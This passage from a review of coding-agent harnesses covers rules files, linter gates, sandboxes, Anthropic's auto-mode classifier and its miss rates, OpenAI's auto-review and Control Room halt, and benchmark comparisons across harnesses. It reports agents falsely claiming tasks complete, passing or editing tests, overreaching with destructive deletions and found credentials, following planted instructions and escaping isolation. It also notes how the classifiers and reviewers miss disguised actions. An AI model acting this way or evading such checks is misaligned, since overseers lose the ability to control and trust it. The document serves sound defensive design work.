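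Anthropic later simplified the design for Opus 4.6 by dropping the sprints and moving evaluation to the end of the build. It kept the planner and the evaluator, but considers the evaluator worth its cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone.

### OpenAI's repository as part of the harness

OpenAI's team put much of its harness into the repository, the folder of code and documents in which its agents work. Lopopolo reasons that an agent can use only the information it can reach while it runs. An agent can't access a design decision made in a chat thread, so the team writes such decisions into the repository.

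The team first tried to put all its guidance into AGENTS.md, a file that the harness adds to the context at the start. The file took up context needed for the task, and its many rules obscured which ones mattered. It also went out of date quickly and was hard to check automatically. The team cut it to about 100 lines that mostly point the agent to a folder of versioned documents, which includes design decisions, product descriptions, and plans with a log of progress and decisions. Automatic checks confirm that these documents are properly structured and linked, and an agent runs regularly to find ones that no longer match the code and propose corrections.

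Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) similarly recommends a short project file that focuses on the code's oddities and refers to other files that the agent can load when needed. Anthropic also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its own coding tests.

Documents alone did not keep OpenAI's code coherent, so the team also enforced its structure. Each area of the product has the same fixed layers, running from data types to the user interface, and code in one layer may depend on other layers only in a set direction. Each area reaches shared functions, such as login, through a single interface. Linters, programs that scan code for violations, enforce these rules and others, such as limits on file size and rules for naming. The team wrote its own linters, so it could put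 repair instructions in the error messages that an agent receives when it breaks a rule.

The agents can also inspect the running product. Each change gets its own copy of the application, which the agent can open in a browser, screenshot and restart. The agent can search that copy's logs and performance measurements, which the system deletes when the task ends, so it can check for itself whether it has met a request such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms". The team built these tools because human testing had become the bottleneck.

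Codex copies patterns that already exist in the code, including bad ones, so a poor solution can spread. To counter this, the team wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared helper code instead of writing a new version each time. Another set of agents runs on a schedule to find departures from these principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product and propose small repairs. A person can review most of the repairs in under a minute.

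OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much should block progress. Anthropic's evaluator stops a sprint that misses any threshold. OpenAI's team has few blocking gates, does not require human review, and often reruns an unreliable test instead of holding up a change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can review, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output. The argument depends on faults being easy to reverse, so it is more convincing for an internal test product than for software that moves money.

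### From a written rule to a test

Lopopolo's team turns a rule into code when documenting it isn't enough. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* similarly advises improving the harness whenever the same fault happens several times.

Suppose the architecture document of an online shop says that screens must use the service layer and not read the database directly. A developer asks an agent to add a page that lists a customer's past orders. If the agent has read the document and still has the rule in its context, it will probably comply. But it may not have opened the document, compaction may have removed the rule, or it may copy an older page that breaks the rule. A page that reads the database directly still works, so the ordinary tests pass, and only an attentive reviewer would notice. If agents followed the rule in 98% of 1,500 changes, roughly the number that OpenAI's team merged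 in five months, 30 changes would break it, and later agents could copy any of them.

The same rule as a test might look like this in simplified code:

```
for file in files_in("screens/"):
    for module in imports_of(file):
        if module.startswith("database."):
            fail(file + " reads the database directly. "
                 "Move the query to services/ and call it from here.")
```

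Suppose a project has a test that fails when a page imports the database module. If an agent writes a page that does this, the harness runs the test and returns the error message to the model as a tool result. The agent then moves the query into the service layer and reruns the test, which passes. The test enforces the rule even if the agent never read the document that states it, and the rule takes up no space in the context until someone breaks it.

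The test is narrower than the rule. An agent could pass it by opening its own connection to the database from the page, without importing the forbidden module. It could also edit the test, unless the harness prevents this, as Bhardwaj and colleagues require for every gate. Each test of this kind is a gate with its own false-accept rate, and should be tried on deliberately faulty work in the same way.

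Rules with many exceptions make poor tests. Claude Code's standing instructions once told the model to write no comments by default. Anthropic found this wrong for some complex code and replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code. A linter that banned comments would have applied the rule even there. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by enforcing boundaries and leaving the method open. For example, it requires agents to check the format of data entering the system but does not tell them which library to use.

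Commercial harnesses have moved in a similar direction. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight harnesses from one quarter to the next and found that rules about behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration. They also found that vendors copied directly from one another. Codex, for instance, adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where users can attach their own checks.

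### How far design documents can be trusted

Source code is strong evidence that a mechanism exists in a particular version of a harness. Rombaut ties each finding to a file and line number so that others can check it. Such findings go out of date quickly, and Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three of their earlier observations substantially within about three months. A harness may also include a feature that people don't use. OpenHands has code to divide work among several models, but by default it uses only one.

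Access to the code also affects the conclusions. Rombaut excluded Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source, whereas Barbaste and colleagues analysed a copy that was in circulation. The studies also divide harnesses differently: Barbaste and colleagues count seven parts, Guo and colleagues list six responsibilities, and Rombaut uses twelve dimensions in three layers. These schemes describe much the same software, so the number of parts isn't significant in itself. Neither source-code study measures performance. Rombaut argues that published benchmark scores could not settle which design is better, because the agents ran on different models.

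Engineering reports explain why a part of a harness exists, which is often impossible to tell from the code. Anthropic's report that its agents declared unfinished projects complete is good evidence that this failure occurs. It is much weaker evidence that the feature list fixed the problem, because Anthropic introduced the list, the progress file, the start-up routine and browser testing together in the November design. In the March design, one engineer built the evaluator, tuned it to match their own judgement and then judged the results.

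When Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the March harness by cutting many parts at once, the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. Lopopolo warns that the results of OpenAI's design depend on heavy investment in one repository and may not carry over to others. The OpenAI team does not yet know whether a product written entirely by agents will keep a coherent structure over several years.

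## How harnesses limit what an agent may do

A written rule, such as Anthropic's instruction not to edit tests, works only if the model follows it. A limit enforced outside the model, such as the harness blocking a command or the operating system denying access to a file, stops the action whatever the model has read.

### A rules file and a gate

Many teams keep a page of rules in their repository and treat it as a control on coding agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small repositories with the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri scored their code with tests the agents could not read, and turned off all permission prompts to isolate the effect of the file.

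With the rules file, three of the agents scored within 2.5 points of their results without it, but Codex fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Two of the rules conflicted. One required agents to implement exactly what the task asked, and the other required an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, on any operation that a caller might retry. Codex added the key to operations where the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests, which never supplied a key, failed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests passed, and Dhuri considers its reading of the rules defensible. Each combination ran only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a team could not have counted on all four agents to apply the rules file the same way.

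Dhuri also gave three of the agents opportunities to do something forbidden, such as calling a destructive function or following an instruction planted in the project's files. In half of these runs, a gate between the agent and a mock web service blocked requests using a fixed list and no model. The agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode was the agent in all five, and the gate blocked all 11 of its forbidden requests. In one of these runs, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive function even though the rules file required a second person's confirmation before any destructive call.

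The study can't establish whether the rules file makes such attempts rarer. An error in Dhuri's script put the gate in front of the web service in every run with the file and every run with no file, so there is no record of what those agents would have done without the gate. The file may have had some influence, since OpenCode with no rules file used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs that offered one, but with the file it tried this once, and the gate blocked the request. The gate had a perfect record, but Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance, which nobody can do for a real project.

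### Rules, prompts, sandboxes and bypass modes

Commercial harnesses combine several kinds of enforced limits, which differ in how much work they take to maintain, how often they interrupt people, and what they still allow.

| Limit | Upkeep | Interruptions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Users write and revise them | None for listed actions | Broad rules admit harmful commands |
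| Permission prompts | None | Frequent | People approve without reading |
| Sandbox | New tools and web addresses need configuring | Only at its boundary | Damage inside it, flaws in the isolation |
| Action classifier | Little, unless a team adds its own policy | Rare | Wrong verdicts |
| Bypass mode | None | None | The harness blocks almost nothing |

A permission rule lets the harness allow or refuse a type of action without asking the user. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, work well. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is both convenient and dangerous because a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending data anywhere. Engineers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found users writing rules like this to avoid permission prompts.

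Permission prompts need no configuration, but they depend on the user's attention, and Claude Code users approve more than 90% of them. They also stop an agent left to work overnight until somebody answers.

A sandbox avoids most of these questions by making whole classes of action impossible. An agent that can write only to one folder and has no network connection can run thousands of commands there without asking anyone. But someone has to configure the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own settings, which require sandboxing and include a managed network policy. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so someone has to update it as the work changes.

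The sandbox protects only what is outside it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if Codex runs with full access inside a container (a common type of isolated environment), a malicious project can extract anything available in that container, including Codex's own login credentials. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past controls meant to isolate them.

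Bypass modes turn off approval prompts, and in Codex they also turn off the sandbox. Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations, and OpenAI advises against it. The main exception is an agent that runs inside another barrier. Dhuri's agents all ran in bypass modes, but in a container that could reach only the model provider and the mock service.

### Claude Code and Codex compared

Codex relies first on a sandbox, unlike Claude Code, which relies first on a classifier. By default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, while the operating system blocks network access and writing elsewhere. When a command needs to go beyond these limits, Codex asks the user, or a separate reviewing agent if the Auto-review setting is on.

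Claude Code also has an optional sandbox. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), its classifier-reviewed mode, called auto mode, has been the default for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode or bypass mode, which is a sensible precaution because developers often download projects from strangers.

The two designs leave different gaps. If an agent runs a shell command that deletes unsaved work in the project folder, Codex's sandbox allows it and nobody reviews it, whereas Claude Code would send the command to its classifier. If the agent runs a script that uploads a private file, the upload fails under Codex's default settings because the script has no network connection. In Claude Code without the optional sandbox, the outcome depends on whether the classifier blocks the script.

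Codex's reviewer checks only a small share of agents' actions because most stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

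OpenAI and Anthropic want their reviewers to block largely the same actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. But Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss a model that did harm inside the sandbox or disguised a harmful request as a harmless one.

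### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how the harness sorts tool calls by the damage they could do. The harness immediately runs tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and anything that the user's narrow permission rules allow. It suspends broader rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip auto mode's classifier.

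The harness also lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that the harness can call twice. The first call is a fast filter, in which the model outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the model outputs "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the harness calls it again with the same text and an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and this second answer is final. Most actions pass the filter, so the harness makes the slower second call only occasionally.

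In both calls, the model first compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised it. By default, it trusts only the repository the agent is working in. Companies can add their own systems to the trusted list and write extra rules.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tools, because an agent might argue that a deletion is safe, and a web page it has read might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about them. Without the tool results, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" got the job ID from a database or made it up. Still, the classifier performed worse on Anthropic's set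 of overreaching actions when engineers added the explanations and results. When they removed the user's messages instead, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In one of Anthropic's examples, taken from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies may exist on the developer's computer and on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

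In auto mode, the deletion goes to the classifier because it is a shell command. The classifier receives the user's request and the command. Its fast filter should flag a bulk deletion on a shared server, and its reasoning step then determines whether the request covers the deletion. The classifier should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. It could then show the user the list of branches and ask which to delete. If the user names them, the next deletion command has explicit permission.

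This arrangement saves the user from answering a prompt for every blocked action, but it also gives the agent further attempts. The harness therefore stops and returns control to a person after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total. If the agent is running as an automated job with no one to ask, the harness ends the run. The limit on consecutive denials is the main restriction on repeated attempts. If each attempt at an overreaching action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since the classifier would probably return the same result for similar commands.

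When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if it were a user's message, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorised. The harness therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's request. It runs the classifier again when the second agent returns its work, in case something that agent read has misdirected it.

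### Error rates of the classifier

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes the classifier less strict. An action runs if either stage allows it, so the reasoning stage can release actions that the filter blocked but can't catch those the filter missed. In the earlier calculation, work had to pass both gates, so the second gate could only reduce the amount of bad work that got through. Based on the rates in the table, the reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it, along with about 11% of the overreaching ones and 4% of the leaks.

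Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because false alarms add up over a long session. An agent making only ordinary calls would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 calls on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Each false alarm also makes the agent retry, although it usually finds another way to proceed.

The 17% figure is the most important one for oversight and also the least certain. It comes from 9 of 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic's engineers also used the set to tune the filter and to choose what information the classifier receives. As with the gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired, results may therefore look better on these cases than on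 new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

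The classifier's 83% catch rate is close to the 80% assumed for the developer in the earlier permission-prompt example, but an automatic check costs far less than $2 of someone's time. If it costs one cent, it is worth running on a file edit with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 of damage, because it prevents about eight cents of damage on average. A prompt for the same edit was not worthwhile, so the classifier can cover many small risks that do not justify interrupting a person. For a command that could destroy a production database, a 17% chance of a miss is too high, and Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

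OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions. This result can't be compared directly with those for Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic used real cases and each company chose its own examples. Adversarial testing has found weaknesses in both systems. Anthropic reports that, after fixes, its classifier's miss rate on one outside set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives some facts about the project, including whether a destination for code is public or private. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also receives a list of what has changed. Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The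 company has not published a new miss rate for real overreaching actions.

### Explicit policy definitions

Better-written policies can reduce missed actions and false alarms at the same time. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) studied decision models, which answer each question with a probability and generate no text. Beno gave them artificial tool calls and rules about which actions to block or refer to the user, such as permanently deleting data or reading credentials.

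Each rule began as a single sentence, which left many borderline cases open, such as whether moving a file to the trash counts as permanently deleting it. Beno then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. Across 23 models, the share of rule violations detected rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and false alarms fell for 21 of them. For Jev 1.14, the model that Beno's company chose for its product, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it would have interrupted fell from 31% (77 of 252) to 5% (12 of 252).

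The short definitions caused so many interruptions because the gate checked 23 rules on every action, and a single false alarm was enough to interrupt. Jev wrongly applied a given rule only about 2.5% of the time, but if the errors were independent and evenly spread, 44% of harmless actions would have triggered at least one false alarm. The actual figure was lower because the errors tended to fall on the same actions. A team that adds rules to a gate should therefore count interruptions per action, since a low error rate per rule can still produce more interruptions than users will tolerate.

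The strongest models kept nearly all of their detection gains when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. This suggests that they benefited from learning where each boundary lay and were not just matching familiar commands. The improvement also appeared in 16 further scenarios, where Jev interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15.

These figures probably overstate what a team would see in practice. Language models wrote and labelled all the test cases, and the labels followed the fuller version of the rules, so some of the answers counted as misses under the short definitions were reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is building a product around this kind of gate.

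The main results also leave open the problem Anthropic found hardest, which is deciding whether the user authorised an action. Beno's models judged an action's properties without seeing the user's request. Explicit definitions can help a classifier recognise that a command deletes shared branches, but they can't determine whether a request to "clean up old branches" permitted it.

### Undoing and stopping

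Some mistakes will get past every check, so harnesses also use file checkpoints and git commits to undo them. OpenAI advises developers to start a Codex task with no unsaved changes, work on a separate branch and commit often, so they can undo a small step without losing a day's work. Codex's default sandbox makes the git history folder read-only, so an agent cannot damage the saved versions while it edits the current one.

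Rollback works only if someone kept a copy. A team can restore a deleted branch if a colleague still has it. It can cancel a leaked password, but it can't take back a sent message or data that someone has already used the password to read. Deleting backups is especially harmful because it removes the means of recovery. Beno cites a report of a coding agent that destroyed a company's production storage and every backup on it in nine seconds.

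The strictest limits therefore belong on actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic has added a category of "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The category includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A user at the keyboard can interrupt one session, but a company that runs thousands of agents needs to be able to stop them centrally to limit further damage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers OpenAI's own research jobs, not the agents that its customers run. It is one of the safeguards that the company set out on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

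The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the models under training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This stops useful research too, but it means that disabling Control Room does not let the models keep running.

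The halt cuts off the model but does not necessarily stop a program the agent has already started. It also begins only once a person or a monitor triggers it. The nine-second deletion would have finished well before a 35-second halt took effect, so only a limit set before the command runs can protect against damage that fast.

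## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

Vendors justify their harnesses mainly by describing how the harnesses work and what went wrong without them. Researchers measure how much a harness contributes by giving one model the same tasks in several harnesses and comparing the pass rates, the share of tasks where the agent's result passes the tests.

### The rerun as a yardstick

A gap between two harnesses means little by itself, because an agent's results also vary when it repeats the same tasks with nothing changed. Models generate text partly at random, and one early difference can lead to a different repair. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points.

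Comparing more harnesses widens the gap that chance alone produces between the best and the worst. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical harnesses that each run once will differ by 1.7 points on average. Among seven, the best and the worst will differ by about 4 points on average.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the variation in scores into four parts, which amounts to

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun variation.

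The interaction is the part of a score that comes from the particular pairing of model and harness, beyond their separate average effects. If harness A beats harness B by five points with one model and loses by five with another, the average harness effect is zero and the whole difference is interaction. To separate the interaction from the harness effect, a study needs more than one model, and it must also run each pairing more than once to distinguish the interaction from variation between reruns.

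### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with every model. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had estimated would take an engineer more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted 447 other tasks. The agents had no internet access except to the model. In earlier runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

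No harness led consistently on the hard tasks. Each was best with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over all the models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The larger set allows tighter bounds. Where the table gives two pass rates, they come from two runs.

| Model, 447 tasks | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
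|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 69.7% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 95.1% | 93.1% |

Comparing three pairs of harnesses on each of four models gives twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

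The DeepSeek row shows how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the hard tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of outcomes, switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. The harnesses did not appear to specialize in particular tasks either. In 12 cases, only one of two harnesses passed a task in each of the two rounds of runs, and it was the same harness both times in only 5 of them.

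Liu and Han found similar results outside software repair, though they tested only one model there, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### How small a difference the tests could detect

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Only tasks that one harness passes and the other fails contribute to it, because the rest don't show which harness is better. In Liu and Han's data, two harnesses had different results on about 14% of tasks, or about 6 of the 45 hard ones.

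If the harnesses were equally good, the probability that all six disagreements would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%, just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five disagreements the probability is 6.3%, so the result is not significant even if all five favour the same harness. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. At that rate of disagreement, 45 tasks give at most a 62% chance of detecting a difference of any size. With 447 tasks, the chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points is 80%.

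The hard tasks are therefore weak evidence about any single model. The larger set has more statistical power, but it was too easy for the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5. With that model, all three harnesses passed the same 358 of the 391 tasks and failed the same 15, which left 18 tasks that could distinguish them. If a harness helps only with harder work, this set was unlikely to show it.

### Two exceptions

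OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. The likely cause is OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens on a single reply. When the limit cut the model off mid-reasoning, OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. This ended the run in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 attempts, but it prompts the model to continue, and only one of those runs ended at the limit.

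The 33 failures are about 7% of the tasks, which is close to the whole deficit, though some would probably have failed anyway. Liu and Han raised the limit on 73 affected tasks, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase is consistent with the explanation but not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was ahead instead. It passed 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 percentage points. The cause is unclear. This was the largest difference among 21 comparisons on those tasks, so its size is probably overstated. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

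Claude Opus 5.5 gained little, if anything, from running in Claude Code, its maker's harness. It passed 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs there, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, with intervals ranging from 0 to 4.

### What a solved task costs

The harnesses differed more in cost than in pass rate, but the cost difference again depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per task as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent was the most expensive, at 1.7 to 2.0 times the cost of OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the harnesses' costs were within 8% of one another, and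 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, they were within 3%.

Liu and Han trace the differences to the fixed text sent with each call, the amount of history the harness keeps, and the number of calls. These can offset one another. mini-SWE-agent sends the least fixed text, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it made 141 calls per hard task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

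Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger gap. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each, for 300 attempts. Their main measure is tokens per solved task, which is the tokens used on all tasks, including failures, divided by the number solved. The table gives results for Qwen 3.6 Plus first and MiniMax M2.5 second.

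| Harness | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48%, 38% | 28,142; 36,950 | 18, 25 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50%, 46% | 841,201; 843,286 | 26, 24 |
| OpenCode | 50%, 46% | 1,147,740; 1,546,977 | 22, 27 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while OpenCode appeared to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The 40-fold figure is probably an accounting error. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, at about 18 turns per task, so it used roughly 750 tokens per turn by this count, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that resends its instructions and the conversation at every turn could hardly average so few. Mini-SWE-agent's fixed text alone is longer than 750 tokens, and Goose also loads a list of the project's files at the start.

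One explanation is that Goose's figure leaves out the resent history. Goose's interface reports both a total and a much larger accumulated total, according to documentation on Mintlify, and it is unclear which one Vats and Golev collected. Another benchmark, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), recorded more than 7,000 tokens per request for Goose with every model tested. In that benchmark, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens as Goose on general tasks. The comparison of OpenCode with OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because Vats and Golev counted tokens the same way for both. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other.

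The harnesses also had different limits: all three had a 15-minute time limit, but only Goose and OpenHands-SDK had to stop after 40 turns. Among OpenCode attempts with a recorded turn count, 6 of 48 with Qwen and 14 of 48 with MiniMax reached at least 40 turns. The extra turns could have raised both OpenCode's token use and its pass rate, but the harnesses' average turn counts were too similar to explain a 40-fold gap.

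### Different ways of failing

Vats and Golev found that each harness tended to fail in its own way with both models. Of OpenHands-SDK's 100 attempts, 14 ended with it declaring the task finished when the tests still failed, and 12 ran out of turns. OpenCode ran out of time in 15 attempts. Goose most often stopped on its own without declaring success. They conclude that people can trust OpenCode's claims of success and that Goose accurately reports when it is stuck.

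The labels don't support so strong a conclusion. An attempt counted as a false claim of success only if the agent made a formal "finish" call. In a harness that ends the run at the first reply without a tool call, a confident but wrong closing message would count as stopping without a claim. OpenCode also had no turn limit, so it could not run out of turns.

They also counted no-action turns, in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new shell command. OpenCode averaged about two per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. Vats and Golev treat these turns as a burden on the user, who has to wait for them and read them. But some may have been useful. OpenCode has a separate tool for reading files, while Goose reads text files through the shell, so reading a file could count as an action in Goose but not in OpenCode.

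### Where spreads of 24 points come from

Liu and Han cite two benchmarks where harnesses differed by much more, 23.8 and 27.4 points. Later versions of both include more harnesses, which makes the causes of these differences easier to find.

One cause of differences in score is the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. SWE-bench scores a patch, a text file that lists code changes in a strict format. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) first connected the general-purpose harness OpenClaw with a minimal adapter, which left the model to write the patch itself. The scoring software could not apply 69% of these patches, often because of faults such as wrong line numbers, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software produced the patch. The same model in the same harness then solved 71.2%.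 A comparison that gave one harness a poor adapter would therefore understate that harness's performance.

Zheng and colleagues then compared seven harnesses under a shared protocol, running each pairing of harness and model three times on 350 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points with each of the other two models. Variation between reruns cannot explain gaps that large over so many attempts. Most of the spread comes from GenericAgent, which was the cheapest harness and the worst with every model. Without GenericAgent and a variant of it, the gaps fall to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points.

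Yao and colleagues ran each pairing of model and harness only once, on 274 general tasks such as cleaning sales data and updating repositories. For nine of the ten models, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across the seven harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points. The smaller of these gaps are not far above the 4 points expected from identical harnesses in the earlier calculation. For Qwen3.8-27B, however, the gap was 39.2 points, with scores of 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

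Part of the gap arose because Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, whereas other models used the shell. But Yao and colleagues found calls to missing tools on only 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so these calls cannot account for the whole gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote the plan or the files that the task required.

Leaderboard results are even harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues point out that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. These are separate public submissions, so differences in settings may explain some of the gap.

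### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A related design compares successive versions of a single harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two runs each. The pass rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend. Average token use per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

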